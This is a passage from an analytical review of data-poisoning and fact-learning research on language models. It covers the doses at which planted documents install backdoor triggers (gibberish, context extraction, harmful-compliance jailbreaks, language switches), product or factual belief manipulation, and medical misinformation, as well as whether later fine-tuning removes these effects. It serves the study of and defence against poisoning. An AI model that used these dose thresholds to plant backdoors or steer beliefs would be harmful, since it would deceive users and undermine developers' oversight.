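Accuracy here measures recall in familiar wording, because the test sentences use the same templates as the training text. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of how varied text affects recall, uses a harder test, with only templates that never appeared with the tested fact during training. But Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for calculating the slope between two points, a skill that recall cannot explain. One model solved 60% of the test problems after training on fewer than 5% of all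 possible problems.

### Why a model might ignore the biographies

The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store the facts. Five attributes drawn at random from Gu and colleagues' lists contain about 46 bits of information per person, or about 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. They cite earlier experiments that put a model's capacity at about 2 bits per parameter, or about 140 million bits for this model.

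Their explanation is that web text competes for the same capacity. Training reduces the average error over the whole mixture, so an ideal learner would spend each unit of capacity where it reduces that error most. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the data, and any one fact makes up a fraction p of the biographies. A bit of capacity spent on that fact lowers the total error by r × p. The value of a bit spent on web text depends on how much the model has already learned from it. If the error on web text falls with capacity M as A / M^α, the same form as the second term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, one more bit lowers it by α × A / M^(α+1). Web text makes up the remaining 1 − r of the mixture, so the facts are worth learning only if

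r × p > (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1)

A small model can still improve a lot by learning common patterns in web text, so it uses all its capacity on them. A larger model gains less from learning more of these patterns, so storing a rarer fact becomes worthwhile. The biographies all appear equally often, so they become worth learning at the same model size, and the change is sudden. The argument closely resembles the one in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

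The formula predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls in proportion to 1 / M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of widely different frequency and looked for the most frequent group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, compared with 1.283 predicted from the error on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, which more than offsets the tenfold dilution in a Chinchilla-optimal series. Although a fact's share of the training data matters at every model size, facts just above the threshold in a small model would stay above it in a large one if the relation holds at larger scales.

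Gu and colleagues also derived a remedy from the formula, which is to use fewer biographies at the same mixing ratio so that each one appears more often. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies at a 20% ratio reached only 0.4% accuracy. When they discarded half of the biographies, accuracy rose to 37.5%. Keeping 56.25% gave 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% gave only 1.2%, even though the repetitions of each biography fell just from about 89 to about 80.

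The forgetting rate Chang and colleagues measured would not have predicted these failures. At a ratio of 20%, each of the 320,000 biographies reappeared about every 160 million tokens, while their forgetting line for a 1-billion-parameter model reaches zero only after about 39 billion tokens. But their model was 14 times as large and had to store only 120 passages, so a fact could fade slowly there and still be lost quickly in a small model that has to store much more competing material.

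The capacity argument assumes a fully trained model and leaves out the order of the training text. The experiments also used far higher shares than most planting experiments. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to be less visible in real collections such as Wikipedia, which mix facts of different frequency and difficulty. Each fact could still have its own threshold, but the thresholds would fall at different doses, so the average would rise smoothly.

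### Adding and removing documents about real facts

Invented facts make the dose easy to control, but they cannot show which existing documents teach a model what it knows. Nadkarni and colleagues studied this in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters by repeating a short stretch of training on changed data. They selected test questions that a model began to answer correctly at a particular checkpoint, searched the training data used just before that checkpoint for documents that seemed relevant, and replaced them with unrelated ones.

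To promote learning instead, they replaced unrelated documents with relevant ones moved forward from the next stretch of data. Apart from these swaps, they kept the data, its order and the training settings the same. They also repeated every run, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

For simple facts, such as the capital of France, a document counted as relevant if it contained both names ("Paris" and "France"). Replacing these documents, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the data, lowered accuracy on the selected facts and hardly affected the others. Accuracy on the selected facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when every document that mentioned either name, between 17% and 44% of the data, was replaced.

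Moving documents forward raised accuracy on facts the model had not yet learned, but not to 100%, the level the original model reached on those facts at the next checkpoint. Results on harder multiple-choice questions varied more. With documents chosen by keyword search, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on selected questions from SciQ, a science test, rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions from OpenBookQA, another science test, rose only from 15.2% to 22.7%, still below the 27.6% baseline, and fell slightly when a neural search method chose the documents. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that adding relevant documents does not guarantee learning and that removing them does not always prevent it.

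Earlier training may account for some of this, because the model had already trained on billions of tokens that the researchers left unchanged. The search for relevant documents was also imprecise. GPT-5 checked a sample and judged that only 10% to 61% of the matched documents, depending on the test and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. The number of matched documents can therefore be several times the number that state the fact.

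## Poisoned text held at a fixed share of the corpus

Unlike canaries and invented biographies, some planted text is harmful. Security researchers use it to estimate what an attacker could achieve by getting pages into a training corpus. They call a document poisoned if it is meant to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Often this is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters.

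Souly and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data set the dose as a percentage of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1%, which would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. A percentage is the natural unit when an attacker can alter part of a source that developers use. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could change at least 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, so by their calculation this attacker would control up to 0.27% of that corpus.

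A percentage measured in a cheap experiment applies to a commercial training run only if the effect depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues questioned that assumption and fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which plant gibberish or unprompted switches into French, still set the dose as a percentage across four model sizes.

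### Four behaviours at a dose of 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, all on 100 billion tokens. The smallest model had about 166 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. At a dose of 0.1%, every model trained on 100 million planted tokens. Because the corpus was always the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of planted tokens from the effect of their share of the corpus.

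The researchers planted four behaviours in separate models, writing the poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant. Three were backdoors activated by a trigger. What the researchers call denial of service makes the model produce gibberish. Context extraction makes it repeat the text it was given, which could expose private instructions, and a jailbreak makes it comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, has no trigger. Its planted conversations favoured one product over a competitor, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

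The models then went through two steps of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trained them to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization trained them to favour the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after both steps.

Denial of service was the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate language model exceeded 100, meaning roughly that the separate model gave the average token a probability below 1%. The poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses when the trigger was present, and their responses were otherwise indistinguishable from those of unpoisoned models.

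Context extraction also persisted, and it was the only behaviour that clearly grew with model size. Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with a hand-written prompt designed to extract the same text from an unpoisoned model. The trigger worked slightly worse than the prompt at 604 million parameters and better at larger sizes. Belief manipulation persisted for both products and facts, on questions that had not appeared in training.

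The jailbreak did not measurably persist. Unsafe answers were not consistently more common in the poisoned models, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the original model trained on the full corpus.

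Zhang and colleagues varied the dose only for denial of service, repeating the pretraining at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) for every model size. The backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001% and above, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect therefore levels off somewhere below 10 million planted tokens, well under the standard dose of 100 million. The minimum dose for the other three behaviours is unknown. It may be higher, because the team chose denial of service for this test as their most potent attack.

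### Medical misinformation at a dose of 0.001%

Alber and colleagues tested false medical claims at a dose in the same range, in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, their medical centre, they added AI-generated misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training corpus. TechSpot reports that they selected 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appeared in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents.

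According to TechSpot, the team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. These are percentages of the medical text, so the share of the whole corpus was much smaller. The resulting models produced more false information on the targeted topics, and also more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The team then reduced the dose. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, describes the outcome measure as how often the model completed adversarial prompts with harmful text. Neither account specifies whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and the two would differ greatly if harmful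 completions were rare to begin with. TechSpot adds that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. That figure alone does not measure the effect of the poison, because unpoisoned models also make medical errors.

The poisoned models performed about as well as the unpoisoned ones on five medical benchmarks. A dose-response curve based on those scores would have been flat, even though the frequency of harmful completions varied with the dose.

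Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Both the corpus and the number of articles are 20 times as large as in their experiment, so the estimate assumes that the effect depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. If it depended on the number of articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough.

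### Preference between two names

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took a fuller set of measurements. They tested three doses at each of five model sizes, both before and after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured most behaviours only after post-training, so their results do not show how much of the effect post-training removed.

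The planted text favours one of two competing companies. Graf and colleagues used three pairs from the earlier study: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favour the first company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 of these and kept 20 for testing.

The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to two answers to a held-out question, which were identical except that the names were swapped. A score of 100% means the model always assigned a higher probability to the answer that favours the planted name, and 50% means it had no overall preference. The effect of a dose is the difference in score between the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one of the same size.

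The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The poisoned text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of those tokens. The lower doses are closer to what an attacker could now achieve by controlling part of Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the newer collection from which they took their web text, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the documents.

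The table gives the results for the base models, averaged over the three pairs of names. Shifts are in percentage points, and brackets show the approximate number of planted tokens, calculated from the model's size and dose.

| Parameters | Score without poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) |
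| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1.0 million) | +19.6 (10.4 million) |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28.4 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

Graf and colleagues describe the effect on base models as roughly stable across sizes, particularly at the higher doses. At 0.1%, the shifts all lie between 18.6 and 20.7 points, but at 0.001% the shift nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest.

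The stability at 0.1% is probably due to saturation. Raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added 9.1 points in the smallest model but only 0.3 in the largest, so the effect in the largest model had already levelled off at 0.01%. At 0.1%, all five models have reached about the same level, so comparing them shows little about how the required dose changes with model size.

The plateau may also reflect how little distinct text was planted. The published examples are about 60 tokens long. At that length, each of the 40 planted examples appeared about 11 times in the smallest model's training data at the lowest dose, and more than 20,000 times in the largest model's at the highest. Beyond some point, further copies of the same 40 answers may have had no more effect on the models' answers to the 20 held-out questions. A more varied set might have produced a higher plateau.

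### The same share is more text in a larger model

In this series, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trains on 20 times as many tokens as the 65-million-parameter model, so keeping the share constant means planting 20 times as much text. At 0.1%, that is 52 million tokens for the larger model and 2.6 million for the smaller one. The similar shifts at this dose therefore do not show that 2.6 million planted tokens would have been enough to produce a similar shift in the larger model.

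Some models in the table trained on similar amounts of planted text. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points with 284,000, although it trained on 11 times as much text overall. The extra planted text can also explain the rise along the 0.001% column. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the smallest model's results at 260,000 and 2.6 million planted tokens gives a shift of about 12 points at 520,000, compared with the 11.2 points measured for the largest model with that amount.

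Most of the other results also fall within about a point of the smallest model's curve when plotted against planted tokens. The main exception is the 150-million-parameter model at 0.01%, whose shift of 16.0 points is about 3 points above the curve. Each score is based on only 60 held-out questions, 20 for each pair of names, so a difference of this size could be noise.

In these results, the number of poisoned documents predicts the effect in base models better than their share of the corpus does. But the corpus and the model grow together in this series, so it has the same confound as a Chinchilla-optimal one. Training models of one size on different amounts of data would have removed the confound, but Graf and colleagues did not do this.

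### What remains after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same chat and safety conversations, none of which contained poisoned text. The next table gives the shifts that remained after fine-tuning, again compared with an unpoisoned model fine-tuned the same way. The last column is the shift at 0.1% divided by the base model's shift at that dose.

| Parameters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Part of the 0.1% shift retained |
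|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 | 14% |

The share of the shift retained after fine-tuning falls from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. At the lower doses, it falls from about 60% to about 20%. In the smallest model, more poison still leaves a larger shift after fine-tuning. In the two largest, the remaining shifts are small at every dose and no longer increase with it, even though the amount of planted text varies a hundredfold.

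Larger models may learn more from the same data, which could let them pick up the planted preference from fewer examples and also lose it more readily when they train on the same set of clean conversations. Part of the fall could also come from the test, because Graf and colleagues questioned the base models in the format of the planted text and the fine-tuned models in a chat format. A model that had tied the preference closely to the original format would appear to have lost it.

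The format of the planted text made little difference before fine-tuning. Besides conversations labelled "User" and "Assistant", Graf and colleagues planted versions labelled "Q" and "A" and versions without labels. At a dose of 0.1%, all three formats shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points at every model size. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled text had the largest remaining effect in the smallest model (9.0 points) and none in the largest (−0.3). The "Q" and "A" version still had an effect of 2.2 points in the largest model.

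The decline with size may not continue in larger models, since Zhang and colleagues found that the bias persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters after both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The two experiments used different corpora, fine-tuning data and numbers of planted comparisons, any of which might explain why the bias lasted in one and mostly faded in the other.

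### From a preferred answer to a decision

Both studies measured belief manipulation by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two prepared answers. The model might write neither answer when generating text freely, so a shift of 19 points on this measure does not mean that it recommends Citroen in 19% more conversations.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how far such a preference carries over into decisions. They continued training eight existing models on text that included 1,000 statements of each false fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. As controls, they trained the same models on matching text with the true capitals. The models trained on the false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases on average.

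In a follow-up game, a program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about which group of four contained the capital. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the misled models than with the controls.

The game reduces the effect somewhat, since the program can correct one wrong answer in seven. But the gap was already present in individual answers. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the group with the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

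The preference measure can also miss an effect. Some of the models wrote the false claim in their own words despite giving the true capital a higher probability in the direct comparison. The misled models' accuracy in the game also fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In one case the drop was far larger than the increase in false capitals could explain, because inconsistent answers often led the program to a third city.

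## The 2025 finding that about 250 documents suffice at every model size tested

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues planted the same number of documents in corpora of different sizes, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues had done. They planted up to 500 documents in corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, in what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiment up to that time. At every corpus size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, even though they made up a far smaller share of the largest corpora.

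### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the corpus. They repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

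The planted behaviour was the denial of service that Zhang and colleagues had used, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. Researchers can measure this behaviour in a base model at any point during pretraining. They can't measure a jailbreak this way, because a base model continues harmful text anyway and learns to refuse only in post-training.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of held-out text with and without the trigger, and computed the average perplexity of the continuations in each case. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. They measured the effect as the perplexity with the trigger minus the perplexity without it, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text is noticeably degraded at that point.

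All 72 models were trained on some poisoned documents, so there was no unpoisoned model for comparison. The effect was measured by comparing prompts with and without the trigger in the same model, and an odd string might confuse any model, poisoned or not. That is unlikely to explain the results, because the trigger had no lasting effect in any of the runs with 100 documents. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size.

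The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each of the four Chinchilla-optimal corpora this is. The last two columns are approximate readings from training curves published by Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the 250 documents | Documents processed when perplexity began to rise | Rise in perplexity late in training |
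|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

### Why 100 documents failed

One hundred documents were too few because training ended before the trigger had much effect on the generated text. With 500 documents, the increase in perplexity stayed near zero on all four curves for the first 20% to 25% of training, which corresponds to 100 to 125 documents. It then climbed steeply and had mostly leveled off by 55%.

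The dose-response curve is therefore S-shaped, and the three doses fall on different parts of it. For the smallest model, 250 documents were only just past the steep part, and it reached about 240. With 500 documents, it finished between 355 and 460, the same range as the other models. For the three larger models, doubling the dose from 250 to 500 did not increase the effect further.

### How well the results support "near-constant"

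Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents determines whether the attack succeeds, and that their share of the training tokens does not. The smallest model's results alone rule out share as the sole cause. In its 6-billion-token corpus, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens and the attack failed. In its 24-billion-token corpus, 250 documents made up only 0.00175% and the attack succeeded. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 100 documents failing at 0.00084% and 250 succeeding at 0.00053%. Each comparison uses a single model size, so differences in model size cannot explain why the smaller share succeeded.

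It is harder to tell from three doses whether the required number is really constant. Suppose that it grows with the number of training tokens, D, according to

required number = k × D^a

If a is 0, the required number of documents is the same for every corpus. If a is 1, it grows in proportion to the corpus, so the required share is constant. The paper does not estimate a in this way, but we can use its doses to calculate how large a could be.

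At every model size the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest. The data grew 21.7-fold, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. This gives

a < log(2.5) / log(21.7) ≈ 0.30

At that limit, a corpus ten times as large would need about twice as many documents. Including the smallest model's half-sized corpus widens the range of corpus sizes to 43-fold and lowers the limit to 0.24.

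Both figures describe the combined effect of more clean text and a larger model, because the two grew together. With the model held at 600 million parameters, the amount of data varies only fourfold, and the limit rises to log(2.5) / log(4), or about 0.66, so the required number could grow with the square root of the corpus size. For example, the threshold might be 110 documents in 6 billion tokens and 220 in 24 billion, and an experiment with doses of 100 and 250 would not detect the difference.

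The training curves narrow the range. In the 600-million-parameter model, the steep part of the climb came between about 150 and 250 documents in all three corpora. If the threshold stayed within those bounds, a is at most about 0.37. The 2-billion-parameter model climbed after 100 to 200 documents in the same corpora, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to climb after 100 to 125. The largest models needed somewhat fewer documents than the smallest, even though they trained on far more clean text. This would make the combined exponent slightly negative.

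Clean text also seems to dilute the effect slightly. A run with 250 poisoned documents has twice as much clean text between them as a run with 500. The smallest model began to respond after about 190 poisoned documents in the 250-document run and after 100 to 125 in the 500-document run. The two largest models also responded a little later with 250 documents, while the 2-billion-parameter model showed no clear difference. These readings are rough, and models in the 250-document runs were also further into training when they had processed the same number of poisoned documents. Still, the readings fit the earlier account, in which clean text weakens the effect and larger models make up for it.

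The difference matters most for small models trained on very large corpora. The experiment covered 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the survey of base models described earlier gives a median of about 1,040 for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. At that median, a 2-billion-parameter model would train on about 2 trillion tokens, 26 times as many as at 40 tokens per parameter. If the required number of documents grew at the fastest rate the doses allow, it would rise from 250 to about 2,200. The number would then no longer be nearly constant, although the documents would still be a tiny part of the corpus.

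### The same number of examples at different shares

Souly and colleagues tested dilution more directly in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. To save computation, they resumed its pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through the original run. Instead of gibberish, they planted a switch from English to German after a trigger, which changes only the language of the output and keeps the text coherent. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model switches to German.

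All the runs had the same length, which the paper gives as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. A run with a higher share has also processed more poisoned examples by the end of training, so comparing only the finished models would not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number. Souly and colleagues instead compared checkpoints from different runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples. Although a run at 0.1% needs 50 times as much data as a run at 5% to reach a given number, the success rates at equal numbers were similar.

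At a fixed model size, this comparison covers a much wider range of shares than the pretraining runs do, but only over a short period. A batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains about 2.1 million tokens, so even 300 steps cover only about 630 million. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, the 250 poisoned documents were on average a billion tokens apart. The Pythia runs therefore provide little evidence of how much a model forgets over an interval that long.

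Souly and colleagues also tested whether the amount of clean text a model had already processed changed the effect of poisoning. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples, using the same low learning rate. The attack reached a high success rate on every checkpoint after about four batches, although the last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. At the checkpoints' original learning rates, the attack needed about the same number of batches, but results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier. Huang, Yang and Potts, however, found that later Pythia checkpoints memorized longer passages, so earlier training may matter more for memorizing exact wording than for learning a simple response to a trigger.

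### Documents or gradient steps

The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues varied this share (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). At a fixed share, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to the number of examples needed. Under these settings, poisoned examples made up 2% to 50% of all sequences, so the reported range of 0.1% to 5% probably includes other runs or uses another measure.

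They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive parameter updates on poisoned data. At a density of 50%, about 500 poisoned sequences contribute to a single update. At 10%, the same 500 are spread over five updates, and each update can build on what the previous ones changed. Huang, Yang and Potts similarly found that a single planted passage leaves a weaker trace in a larger batch.

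Success seems to depend on both the number of poisoned examples and the number of training steps. Models trained at higher densities needed more poisoned examples but slightly fewer steps, and about four steps were enough with fully poisoned batches. Souly and colleagues leave the relation between the two quantities for further study.

In the main pretraining runs, the poisoned documents were spread so thinly that almost every one must have been the only one in its batch. The number of poisoned documents was therefore nearly equal to the number of poisoned updates, and the threshold of 100 to 250 could refer to either. The documents also had a similar average length in every run, so these experiments do not show whether half as many documents of twice the length would have the same effect.

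### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat with very different amounts of clean data on the same model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already acts as an assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and the rest were harmless instructions. When they mixed the examples at random, the attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

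They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune. In one version of the test, using the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The required share therefore fell from several percent to less than a tenth of a percent. By the calculation used above for pretraining, a is at most log(90/50) / log(100), or about 0.13.

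The learning rate had a larger effect than the clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The threshold is thus "near-constant" only for a given training setup, and it can be several times as high in another.

They also used a program to search for simple formulas that predict the success rate from the number of poisoned examples, β, and the size of the dataset, n. For the Llama model, the search produced

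success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. The required number grows extremely slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For the Pythia experiments, the program found a formula that does not contain n. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit equally well within the range they tested, so the ones it found can't be treated as laws for much larger datasets.

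### Clean text that comes afterwards

In all the experiments that support a near-constant number of poisoned examples, the effect was measured while the model was still training on new poisoned examples mixed with clean ones, or just after the poisoned examples stopped. The results change when a long stretch of clean training follows.

Souly and colleagues continued training several poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, starting when the success rate was close to 100%. The rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. One model lost the behaviour faster than another at first but had a higher rate after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three distributions, they drew no conclusion about which one makes the behaviour last longest. In a separate run, they trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five poisoned batches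 and then on clean text for the rest of the original schedule. Its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same pattern that Chang and colleagues observed for invented facts.

Immediately after the poisoning in that run, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour too. Training on clean data quickly corrected this, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. The model's scores on standard tests were within one percentage point of the original model's, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

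When all the poisoned examples in the Llama experiments came before the harmless instructions, the attack's success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 of those instructions. The same number had made little difference when mixed with the poisoned examples. Clean text can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably once the model sees no more poisoned examples, just as it weakened the effect of passages planted early in Hubble's training.

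Much less training is enough when it targets the planted behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues prepared 2,000 German questions with English answers to imitate the post-training that teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. About 100 of these reduced the attack's success rate on a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo model to below 30%, and the full set reduced it to nearly zero on the Pythia model. These conditions favour the defender because the examples directly oppose the planted switch to German. A developer who did not know what an attacker had planted could not choose examples so precisely.

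### Later tests of the count

Other groups have since varied clean and poisoned data separately in fine-tuning. In the most systematic test, *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted an unwanted action in a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. They trained 161 versions with different numbers of poisoned and benign examples. Below a certain number of poisoned examples, none of the versions acquired the behaviour, even when those examples made up about half of the data. Above that number, the behaviour became common. The success rate showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

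Near the threshold, the attack mostly failed in some runs and succeeded almost every time in others, even though the runs differed only in their random seed and had nearly the same training loss. A threshold estimated from one run per dose could therefore be well off, and even the three seeds per configuration that Souly and colleagues used leave some uncertainty.

In these runs, the amount of benign data instead affected whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues found that it usually did when there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones. When there were more poisoned examples, most of the affected models also showed the behaviour without the trigger. The experiment covers one model size, one kind of behaviour and a fourfold range of benign data, so it tests dilution more narrowly than Souly and colleagues did with their hundredfold range.

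*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a smaller test of an attack that makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, the amount of data the model reproduced nearly word for word changed little when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

In some settings, clean data even strengthens the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never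 otherwise.

Their explanation is that the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together in the poisoned data. The model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to link the trait to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

fraction of the trait shown = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(t + q × m))

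Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants c and t describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the name and to the task, respectively. As m grows, the last term shrinks and the fraction approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues chose c = 1,500 as an illustration, which gives a ceiling of 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500.

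Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset predicted these results on its own. The same 5,000 examples had no effect in one dataset and a strong effect in another, and the same share could work in a large dataset and fail in a small one. In sets of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when all or none were. An effect still required at least about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

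Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where adding clean data may not strengthen the effect as it did in their experiments. When poisoned examples were so rare that the average batch contained fewer than one, more clean data weakened the effect again, and poisoned examples were almost certainly that rare in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues. A web corpus also contains plenty of text without the trigger from the start, so adding more may not teach the model anything new about what the trigger predicts.

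All of these tests measure a specific planted behaviour, whereas *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures how much poisoned text harms a model's predictions of ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity is approximately proportional to the poisoned share raised to a fractional power, and the exponent varies with model size and training time. There is no sign that a small fixed number of documents is enough for the full effect. However, the comparison between poisoned and clean models holds the length of training constant, so it does not show whether the damage in a larger corpus would depend on the share of poisoned documents or their number.

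### How far the finding extends

Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours in pretraining, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not put any of the pretrained models through realistic post-training. They think more complex behaviours might require more documents, and they leave open how often a backdoor from pretraining would survive in a finished assistant. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or to bypass a model's safeguards than to produce gibberish.

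*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that gibberish from a 13-billion-parameter model does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger one to steal data. The objection is reasonable, because stealing data requires a correct sequence of actions and producing gibberish does not.

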